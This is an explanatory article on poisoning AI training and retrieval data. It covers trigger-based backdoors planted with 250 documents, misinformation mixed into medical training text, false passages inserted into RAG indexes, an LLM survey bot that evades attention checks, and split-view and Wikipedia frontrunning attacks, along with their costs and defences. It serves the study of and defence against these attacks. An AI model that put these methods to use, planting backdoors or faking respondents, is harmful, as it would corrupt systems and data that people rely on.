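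Those percentages are changes in loss, and the corresponding changes in perplexity are larger. At a loss of 3, which is typical of models this size, perplexity rises by about 0.6% and 3%. For the same shares of random tokens, the curve in the worked example gives rises of 0.7% and 3.7% at 10 billion tokens. The two teams therefore found similar increases in perplexity, although they used different models and different kinds of noise.

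Ru and colleagues also compared models that had gone through the same number of training steps on clean text, and the gap was even smaller. This supports the idea that noise does much of its harm by displacing clean text.

The proposed explanation is that random strings almost never appear in real writing, so a model can distinguish prose from noise after a few tokens, and what it learns about one need not disturb its predictions about the other. Noise also has very little pattern to learn, and the models' loss on it fell only very slowly during training.

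Perplexity is only a proxy for usefulness, so the team also tested the models on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. With a simple classifier on top of each language model, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models trained with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. The noisy models predicted text from Wikipedia and research papers slightly better than the clean one.

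Ru and colleagues still warn that noise can hurt performance on tasks even when the loss barely changes. The warning may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one variant, in which 5% of the data was noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That model had a lower loss on clean text than the one with ordinary random noise, but its average accuracy on the tasks was only 69.8%. The deficit disappeared with a slightly more flexible classifier on top of the model.

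Gibberish is therefore a poor way to lower a model's general quality. Ru and colleagues contrast it with low-quality and machine-generated text, which earlier researchers found could make a model worse the longer it trained. With random noise, longer training kept improving the model. A plausible reason is that poor text resembles good text, which makes the two hard for a model to separate. If so, the text that does most harm to a language model looks normal, as the wrong birth years do in the million-record table.

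### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known recent finding on poisoning seems alarming compared with these results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

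The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model.

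Souly and colleagues measured success by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the two sets of output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as clear degradation, and with 250 documents every size of model ended above 200. A chart from Anthropic, the AI company that worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and others, shows almost no effect during the first half of training. The effect appeared last in the smallest model and was weakest there, ending at about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 in the three larger models.

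The models' output had high perplexity only after the trigger and otherwise stayed coherent. The study therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but gives no reason to think that they can lower a model's general quality. If the curve fitted by Subramanyam and colleagues held at such low rates, 420,000 tokens of gibberish among 10 billion would raise perplexity by less than 0.001%. That is a very long extrapolation, and the theory of Halder and colleagues allows for damage that fades more slowly as the poisoning rate falls. But even an increase a hundred times larger would be hard to detect.

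In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples more directly. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and very little on how much clean text came between them. The model stayed in English on ordinary prompts and on prompts with a similar but different trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

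Larger models may also learn planted behaviour more readily. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports this for 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset). It too measures specific harmful behaviour, not whether the models became worse in general.

### Number or share

A fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model at every dataset size tested so far, but damage to overall quality grows with the share of the data that is poisoned. Both findings can be true because clean data compete with poison that lowers overall quality but not with poison that plants a backdoor.

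Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, and its owner then adds ten times as much clean text. The new text does not mention the trigger phrase, so it does not contradict the poison. The model is still trained on 250 examples of the trigger followed by gibberish, which is enough for it to learn the connection.

General quality is how well the model predicts ordinary sentences, and every clean document improves it. When added clean text makes the dataset about ten times larger, the same 250 poisoned documents make up about a tenth of their former share. If damage is proportional to that share, it also falls to about a tenth. To do the same damage as before, the attacker would have to increase the number of poisoned documents in proportion to the clean ones.

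Many real cases lie between these extremes. A fact about an obscure person or a small town may appear in a few dozen documents out of billions. Only those documents compete effectively with poison on that subject, so it is more useful to compare the number of bad records with the number of good records about the same thing. The size of the rest of the dataset hardly matters. None of the training runs described here measured this case, but the conclusion follows from the same reasoning as the small-town example in the million-record table.

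The experiments suggest that it is hard to make a large dataset less useful across the board. Random noise raises a language model's perplexity by less than 1% even when it makes up several per cent of the tokens, which in a 10-billion-token dataset is hundreds of millions of tokens. Attacks that affect a narrow subject or a chosen trigger are easier.

### What the runs leave open about commercial data

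In all these experiments the researchers decided how much poison reached the model. A company that trains a commercial model usually filters its text first, and a filter could remove most gibberish. The rate that matters for damage is the one that remains after filtering, which may be far below the rate at which an attacker planted the material. Ru and colleagues point out that filtering is often incomplete, because checking so much text takes a lot of computing power. They mention that people found a considerable amount of nonsense in the Chinese text behind the tokenizer of GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. (A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens.)

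Poisoned text that gets past a filter, by luck or because an attacker designed it to, will tend to look like ordinary writing, so the runs with random characters provide little evidence of how harmful it is. The damage per token could be higher, because the model cannot separate this text from good data, or lower, because a plausible document with one false statement still teaches the model plenty of correct grammar and true facts.

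The evidence is also limited in scale, because the largest model Halder and colleagues trained had 1.29 billion parameters. They found that sensitivity changes with both model size and training time, so their curves cannot be safely extended to a commercial model that is many times larger and has trained on far more text.

Finally, the design requires a second model, trained on the same text without the poison, to show that the poisoned model is 0.7% worse. Even that text is only assumed to be clean. Subramanyam and colleagues gave unaltered web text a quality score of 1, although it must contain errors. A company has one dataset and no version of it that it knows to be free of tampering. If its new model had a perplexity of 36.8, the company could not tell that the figure would have been 36.5 without the poison.

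## Experiments in which ordinary tests miss the damage

A company that has no version of its model trained on clean data can still check the model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If it suspects the data, it can count values and look for odd records. Several research teams have deliberately corrupted data and found that checks like these gave normal results.

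### Medical misinformation in one token out of 100,000

The best-known example is a study that Alber and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They worked with the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. TechSpot reports that they picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and that these 60 topics appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce misinformation on the targeted topics. They also wrote more harmful text on medical subjects that the team had left alone.

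The team then lowered the dose, in one run replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. Tangermann quotes the sentence with this figure in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, but its wording leaves unclear whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of answers had been harmful before, the new share would be about 10.5% for a relative rise and 14.8% for a rise in percentage points. TechSpot instead reports that, at the same poison rate, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

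The figure of 0.001% makes the poison sound more diluted than it was. If vaccines are a topic of average size among the 60, they take up about 0.075% of the Pile, and the false articles made up roughly 1.3% of the training text about them. This estimate is crude because it mixes documents with tokens and vaccines are probably a bigger topic than most. But it comes closer to comparing bad and good records on the same subject, which is the comparison that matters.

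The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that the team used. Medical benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can answer a question about kidney function correctly and still write something false about vaccines. The team found the damage by comparing text written by the poisoned models with text from clean ones. This check is slower because free text has no answer key, so somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. An owner also has to think of asking about vaccines.

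The 2,000 false articles, about 500 tokens each, cost $5 to generate. The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must poison the same share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed only the same number of documents. That assumption is safer here because false articles about vaccines compete with true ones. The estimate covers only the cost of generating the articles, which an attacker would also have to get into the dataset.

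The researchers argue that an attacker only needs to host harmful text online. NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, describes how invisible code on a web page could hide fake articles from human visitors while crawlers still collect them. In the experiment, however, the team replaced genuine text in a copy of the Pile, whereas an outsider could only add text. The result is good evidence of what misinformation does once it is in the training data, but it doesn't show how much would get there.

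Further training and better prompts did not repair the models, but the team had more success screening their output. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claims about them against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also gives the screen's F1 score as 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that are right, so the two figures together imply that about 80% of the alarms were right.

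That second share would probably be lower in practice. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, the screen would raise more than three false alarms for every correct one. It is still useful to a hospital because nobody has to know that the training data were poisoned. Screening the data instead is harder. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of health systems, calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

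### Why an average can stay level

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about vaccines. A clean model gets 80% right in every subject, so it answers 800 questions correctly, including 16 on vaccines. A poisoned model gets only 8 of the vaccine questions right but matches the clean model on everything else. It is half as accurate on vaccines, but its overall score is 79.2%, compared with the clean model's 80%.

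Nobody would notice that drop, because the standard error of a score near 80% on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 percentage points. If the model happened to gain eight correct answers elsewhere, the average wouldn't change. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of tests for poisoning aimed at particular tasks, compared 12 models with poisoned versions of themselves on three general benchmarks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The scores differed by 1.0 point on average, and the poisoned version did slightly better in 16 of the 36 comparisons.

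Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, report a case in which an average score hid large losses in individual subjects. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then tested it on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Overall, it scored 0.46 points higher than a comparison model that had only been trained to follow instructions, but it scored 16 points lower in Global Facts and 15 points lower in Abstract Algebra.

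The false statements probably weren't the main cause of the loss. A matching model trained on the true capitals scored only 0.31 points above the poisoned one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and both scored more than four points below the original model. Tian and Rizoiu attribute most of the loss to forgetting, which is common when a model is trained further. Whatever the cause, the case shows that an average can hide a lot of damage.

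Looking at each subject separately reveals large drops and requires no extra testing. With only 20 questions on vaccines, a fall from 80% to 40% stands out, but a fall to 70% doesn't, because the standard error is about nine points. Among 57 subjects, a few will also drop by chance.

### When the direct question gets the right answer

An owner who knows which fact may have been corrupted can check it by asking the model. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether this is enough, using a game in which a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about a group of four cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. It always follows the same rule, so its choice can change only if the model's answers change.

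With 500 false statements per country, two small models each still preferred the true capital on direct questions in 15 of 33 cases. An audit based on direct questions would have passed those facts. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's answers switched the choice from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. Comparisons between two truthfully trained models showed an average of only 3 equivalent switches for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

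This happened because training had shifted the models' preferences without quite reversing them. On the facts the smaller model still answered correctly, its preference for the true capital had shrunk from a very large margin to almost nothing. The direct question shows only which answer the model prefers, so it misses how narrow the margin has become. The game combines several answers, any of which can come out wrong.

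A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. The models trained on the original posts often repeated the story without the number, so a check for the figure 183 would have missed it.

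Both experiments revealed the damage by comparing the poisoned model's decisions or written answers with those of a matching model trained on truthful data, which an owner seldom has. The attacker also had generous access to the training data. In the bushfire runs, misleading posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, far more than a few Facebook users could expect to contribute to a large dataset.

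### Wrong combinations of ordinary values

Owners can also check the data itself, for instance by counting how often each value occurs. But these counts don't change if someone swaps the birth years of two residents in the million-record table, even though both names are now paired with the wrong year.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) turns this idea into an attack on models that generate images. The attacker changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. The paper's example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as high cheekbones.

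| Group of photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | 13% | 42% |
| High cheekbones, not male | 32% | 3% |
| No high cheekbones, male | 29% | 0% |
| No high cheekbones, not male | 26% | 55% |

In both columns, 45% of the people have high cheekbones and 42% are male, so checking either label alone doesn't reveal the change. But the correlation between the two labels, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises from about −0.25 to above 0.9.

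Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each test and measured the correlation between two features in the generated images. Poisoning raised the correlation between cheekbones and sex from −0.135 to 0.440 in one type of model and from −0.063 to 0.161 in another. For open mouths and lipstick, it rose from 0.131 to 0.483 and from 0.018 to 0.201. In a test on photographs of food, the correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda in the recipes rose from 0 to 0.275. The models reproduced only part of the planted pattern, but all the differences were statistically significant. Researchers who used such generated data in place of sensitive records, such as medical images, would be studying a relationship that somebody had made up.

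The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. The attack leaves the frequencies in the training data unchanged by construction. Mohus and colleagues found no significant difference in frequency between the images generated by clean and poisoned models, but the models varied so much that the test could hardly have detected one. In one set of 20 models, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%. They also describe image quality as nearly identical, but with one of the two model types on CelebA, the poisoned models scored significantly worse in both experiments. They point out, fairly, that a real victim would have no clean model to compare with.

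The attacker also needs to control a large share of the training set. In the table's example, the attacker replaced 70,170 photographs, or 58% of the set. In tests that varied the attacker's share in steps of 5%, the effect became significant only above 10%. An attacker could reach that share by publishing a doctored copy of a dataset, but not by contributing a few hundred photographs.

A check on pairs of features would have exposed the change. Such a check is practical for labelled features, although Mohus and colleagues consider it impractical because the number of combinations grows so fast. CelebA has 40 labels, which make 780 pairs, and a laptop can calculate all the correlations in seconds. If the owner has an older copy to compare against, the altered pair will stand out. The check is harder for features that nobody has labelled, and for new datasets, where a strong correlation may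 be genuine. Mohus and colleagues suggest having experts review the most strongly associated pairs, but they did not test this.

### False passages in a search index

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot's language model writes its answer from the passages in an index that best match the user's question. An attacker who can add passages to the index doesn't need to influence any training.

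*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first published attack of this kind. With five false texts for each chosen question, in a database of millions, it got the model to give the attacker's answer 90% of the time. The poison rate, 0.0005% for five texts in a million, hardly matters because the model receives only the handful of passages that the search returns. If all five false texts are among them, most or all of those passages are false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one false text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

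A test with ordinary questions would miss all of this, because the false passages appear only when someone asks about their subject. The owner could keep a list of important questions with known answers and ask them again after every update, but this would catch only attacks on the listed questions.

More recent experiments have tested false passages that are small edits of true ones. The clearest figures come from *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, in which language models had to tell genuine clinical guidelines from falsified ones. Some of the falsified versions had a drug warning removed, an allergy deleted or a dose changed. In 5,332 tests with such safety changes, the models chose the dangerous version 2,984 times (56%), slightly worse than chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 spotted 98% of outdated versions and 92.5% of made-up citations, but was no better than other models at noticing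 changes in meaning.

The models therefore checked a document's signs of trustworthiness more reliably than its content. Comparing the guideline with the publisher's copy would have revealed every edit. The attacker's access is also less realistic here than on the open web, because a hospital's guidelines normally come from a controlled source. An attacker would have to break into that source or the tool that delivers the guidelines.

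Editing evidence can do more harm than removing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave models claims to check, along with evidence damaged in various ways. With intact English evidence, a Llama model judged 80% of claims correctly. At a corruption level of 40%, removing the most relevant evidence lowered that to 56%, while misleading edits lowered it to 22%. A model can detect that evidence is missing or fall back on what it learned in training, but an edited passage gives it a definite wrong answer. The researchers gave the damaged evidence directly to the model, so the experiment did not test getting it into the index. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) did include that step, with poison rates of 1% and 8%. Its attack outperformed PoisonedRAG's against an AI fact-checker running on each of three language models.

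*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) assumes the most realistic access of the follow-ups, because the attacker only has to publish articles. It tested three AI forecasters that search a news collection before estimating how likely an event is. The researchers added fabricated articles to the collection and measured the effect over 500 questions with known outcomes. Since any extra text might shift a forecast a little, they compared this effect with that of adding harmless articles. Fabricated articles could produce large, confident shifts in the estimates, and the researchers found ways round the defences they tried.

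Forecasts are particularly hard to test. When a forecast is made, there is no correct answer to compare it with. Even after the outcome is known, one bad forecast is weak evidence of a fault, because an event correctly given a 20% chance still happens one time in five. The owner would have to check whether the articles behind the forecast trace back to independent sources.

### Survey answers with nobody behind them

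A survey is also a dataset, and survey makers have long had to deal with careless respondents and simple bots. Their main defence is the attention check, a question that anyone who reads it should get right. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

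The program runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with a single prompt of about 500 words. For each survey it receives an invented age, income, education and home state, and it stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements and makes typing errors. One check was an instruction for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and so did seven of the nine models that Westwood tested.

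Consistency checks also failed to expose the invented respondents. Those with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 had grown-up children and spent no time at children's sports events. Respondents with a postgraduate degree named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, while those who had not finished high school named 30%. Some results did look suspicious. The overall score on capitals, about 75%, is too high for the general public, and the program never agreed with two statements in a questionnaire about wanting chaos. Westwood says a small change to the prompt fixed the second problem.

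Westwood also showed that the program can push a poll's result in one direction when instructed to. In a close race this takes very few answers. Suppose 1,500 people answer a poll, with 735 for one candidate, 705 for the other and the rest undecided. The leader is two points ahead, and 31 extra answers for the rival would reverse the order. These would make up 2% of the enlarged sample, and each would look like an ordinary voter's. A saboteur who wanted only to discredit the poll could add fewer and then announce it.

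An attacker could realistically get this access to surveys that anyone can join online, though Westwood did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, a common test for bots, because doing so would have required black-market services. He argues that researchers should rely less on such surveys. A firm that chooses its respondents at random from a list of addresses and confirms their identities would be much harder to flood with fake answers, but each answer would cost more.

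It is less clear that this is already happening. In a later study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, researchers used a new detection tool and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 from a 13th. The tool recognised all 125 test surveys that the researchers knew to be fake. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks. Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, made the tool and paid for the detection study, and one of Rothschild's co-authors works there.

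The low figure is reassuring for most surveys, to the extent that the tool can be trusted to catch programs designed to evade it, but less so for close polls. The answers of fake respondents who act separately to earn a small payment will partly cancel out, but 15 coordinated fakes, or 1% of a sample of 1,500, can overturn a lead of just under one point.

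## How easily public datasets can be altered

In most of these experiments, the researchers altered data on their own machines, so they never had to get poisoned data into somebody else's dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied that step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measuring how much of ten popular datasets an outsider could have changed with a small budget and no inside knowledge. They did not poison anybody's data. Their work is the split-view poisoning exercise in MITRE's case study.

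### Datasets that are lists of links

Many of the largest image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions for about five billion images. Its makers publish only the list because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset runs a downloader, a program that visits each address and saves the image it finds there.

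When a dataset is published as a list of image addresses and captions, the list stays the same, but the pictures at those addresses can change. People lease domain names for a limited time, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. A later user then receives a different picture from the one the dataset's makers saw, under the same caption. This is called split-view poisoning. The new owner can't edit the captions or add addresses, because both are in the list, and can't affect people who downloaded the pictures earlier.

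An attacker could also break into a website or persuade its owner to swap a picture. The researchers counted only lapsed domains, so in that respect their figures are a minimum.

### Forty thousand pictures for $60

In May and August 2022, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in each dataset. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups came back empty, and as buyable if it had expired and a registrar offered it for sale, excluding names held by speculators. They then calculated how many images someone could control by spending $1,000 on domains, starting with those that had the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

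| Dataset and year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| PubFig, 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

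Across all ten datasets, the share that an attacker could buy ranged from 0.01% to 0.61%. (The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, probably from an earlier round of prices.) Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire. But 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is about 230,000 pictures, while 0.32% of PubFig is only about 190. If backdoors in image models depend more on the number of poisoned records than on their share, as in language models, the big new datasets are the easier targets.

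The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,800 pictures, or 680 per dollar. If a domain costs $12, the attacker needs five domains with about 8,000 pictures each. Spending $1,000 buys only about five times as many pictures as $60 does, because the attacker buys the domains with the most pictures per dollar first.

Such bargains exist because images are spread very unevenly over the web. *OmniCorpus* (2024), a newer collection of web pages with their pictures, draws images from 14 million domains, with a mean of 615 images per domain but a median of six. Most lapsed domains would therefore be nearly worthless to an attacker, and the price of an attack depends on the few that have thousands of pictures.

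A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning on the day it comes out. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some early domains to lapse.

The domain counts date from 2022 and the prices from July 2023. The attack was cheap then, but $60 may no longer be the current price.

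### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain lets an attacker alter a dataset only if people still download pictures from that domain. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They answered each request for a picture with a "not found" error, so downloaders skipped it.

The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from web crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on those domains, including at least one from each domain, and if such pictures made up at least half of that address's requests. By this test, each dataset was downloaded between 2 and 29 times a month. They estimated the total at more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which they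 could have poisoned.

This is solid evidence. Most of these visitors also requested the pictures in the published list's random order, which is hard to explain any other way. The test would miss anyone who spread a download over several machines or took only a subset, and people mostly use subsets of the billion-image lists. It also can't distinguish a student's project from a company's.

### A search for real attacks

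For years, anyone could have bought these domains, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had. They looked for domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different pictures.

For CC-3M, the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, one fitted the pattern of a poisoning attack, but its owner, a speculator, answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison turned up two more domains, but both still had the same owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded their images.

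LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files, and the researchers had only numerical summaries of what each picture showed. By August 2022, nine months after release, 183 million of about 408 million pictures no longer closely matched their summaries. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

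That makes a large, crude attack on LAION-400M unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that changed a thousand pictures on a handful of domains. The next experiment suggests that a thousand may be enough. Anyone checking a rumour of tampering would start with the same 183 million changed pictures, nearly all of them harmless.

### From access to harm

To see what an attacker with access to the records could do, the researchers altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it.

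Someone who buys a domain can replace the pictures it hosts but can't change their captions in the dataset, so the researchers looked for pictures that already had suitable captions. For the word "apple", they chose 1,000 pictures on buyable domains whose captions mentioned apples, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A model trained on these pairs should learn to classify that picture as an apple. They did this for ten words. In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions flagged as unsafe, so that an image generator's safety filter would block those pictures. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

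The attack worked for six of the ten words and nine of the ten harmless pictures, although each target's 1,000 images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. All 20 targets shared one training run, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

This was targeted poisoning, and Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the model got worse in general. The training experiments on noise suggest that it would not, because 40,800 bad pictures among 408 million are too few to lower average quality noticeably. For $60, an attacker could make the model give a wrong answer in a chosen case, or give people good reason to doubt which pictures are genuine.

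### Hashes that few people check

Dataset makers can guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture along with the list, so that downloaders can discard any picture that doesn't match its hash. Only PubFig and FaceScrub, two small and old collections of faces, had such hashes before the study. For each of these datasets, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check them.

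The conference reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection.

The researchers had warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six then began to offer hashes of the images. These six were the four LAION lists, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the downloader that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but checking stayed voluntary. It also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing, and LAION-400M's makers expected many users to prefer more images to safer ones. Three datasets released in 2023 after the researchers published their warning, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

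By default, the current version of the downloader *img2dataset* doesn't check whether a picture has changed since the dataset was published. According to its documentation on PyPI, it computes and stores a hash of each picture, but compares it with the published hash only if the user asks. The documentation suggests this option to users who want to be "extra safe". Stored hashes could help two users find out later that they received different pictures, but they don't keep a poisoned picture out of either user's training set.

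Some newer datasets avoid the problem by storing the images instead of links to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, and gives as one reason that other people can change what is behind a link on the open web. Its roughly 12 million images are free of copyright. Storing the images would be difficult for a list of five billion, most of them under copyright.

### Edits that outlive their correction

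Many text datasets include Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, doesn't want people to crawl the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of all the articles. Of the malicious edits that volunteers reverse, they reverse half within about five minutes. If a snapshot copies an article before volunteers reverse the edit, it keeps the bad version permanently. An attacker who knows roughly when a snapshot will copy an article can edit it shortly before, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

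To get a malicious edit copied into a dataset before it is reversed, an attacker needs a predictable snapshot schedule, which Wikimedia had. In 2022 it took a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Researchers found that they could estimate, to within about an hour, when an article would be copied. In 18 months of edits, they also found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

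The attacker's chances are lower than 32%, because an edit made too late misses the snapshot. With the best balance between editing too early and too late, the researchers estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they examined were more exposed than English, mainly because smaller snapshots follow a more regular schedule.

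The researchers inferred reversal times from words such as "revert" in editors' comments and made no edits themselves. Some of their assumptions favour the attacker, who is never blocked, can make any number of edits and picks the best moment with hindsight. Others work against the attacker, who tries each article only once. Where the snapshot time was uncertain, the researchers also assumed whatever was worse for the attack. The 6.5% is best read as the chance that a single edit gets into the snapshot, because volunteers would surely notice somebody who tried to edit every article in one day.

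The effect on a training set also depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up about 1.5% of the Pile, so even if the attacker completely rewrote 6.5% of the articles, the poison rate would be about 0.1%. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumes that an attacker controls that much of the training data and studies the effect on a model. Wikipedia's share is smaller in newer datasets. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data of recent OLMo models, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The same attack would reach about 0.004% of those documents.

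### Random order or a day's delay

One of the two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when to edit a given article. Bad edits last 2.5 hours on average before they are reversed, a figure raised by a minority that last very long. If a snapshot takes 24 hours, it would include a given bad edit with a probability of about 2.5/24, or 10%.

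The 10% figure for random order is higher than the 6.5% estimate for the existing order, which would mean that shuffling makes things worse. This is probably because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate, while the 10% is a rough average. Either way, the two figures can't be used to estimate how much random order would help.

The case for the second remedy, a delay, is stronger. Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and then apply the reversals that trusted editors made in that time. About 50% of reversals come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so among edits that are eventually reversed, the share that survive in the snapshot would fall from a half to a tenth. A delay would not remove edits that look correct to the volunteers, and it would help less in languages with few moderators.

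Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, reports that the foundation released a new set of exports in January 2026 and cut the schedule from two snapshots a month to one. The old process still produces a widely used file of current articles, which the staff have no plans to remove. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the list of hashes that comes with each new export. The list protects the files only from changes made after the export.

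In these entries the engineers discuss stability and file layout, but not random order or a waiting period for moderators. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but a bad edit that gets through stays in the newest snapshot for longer. The new system also takes in edits in daily batches, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run Dumps 2.0 main DAG at a daily cadence rather than hourly*. Frontrunning could be easier than in 2022 if this captures all articles at one known moment, or harder if later reversals are still included. The 6.5% estimate can't be applied to either case.

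Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, can set their own schedule for fresh snapshots, so an outsider would find the timing hard to predict. Many other users rely on old snapshots. Kamali (2025), in *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly*, complained that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing data and models, dated from 2023. Any bad edit in that copy was still reaching new users two years later, even if volunteers had quickly corrected the article.

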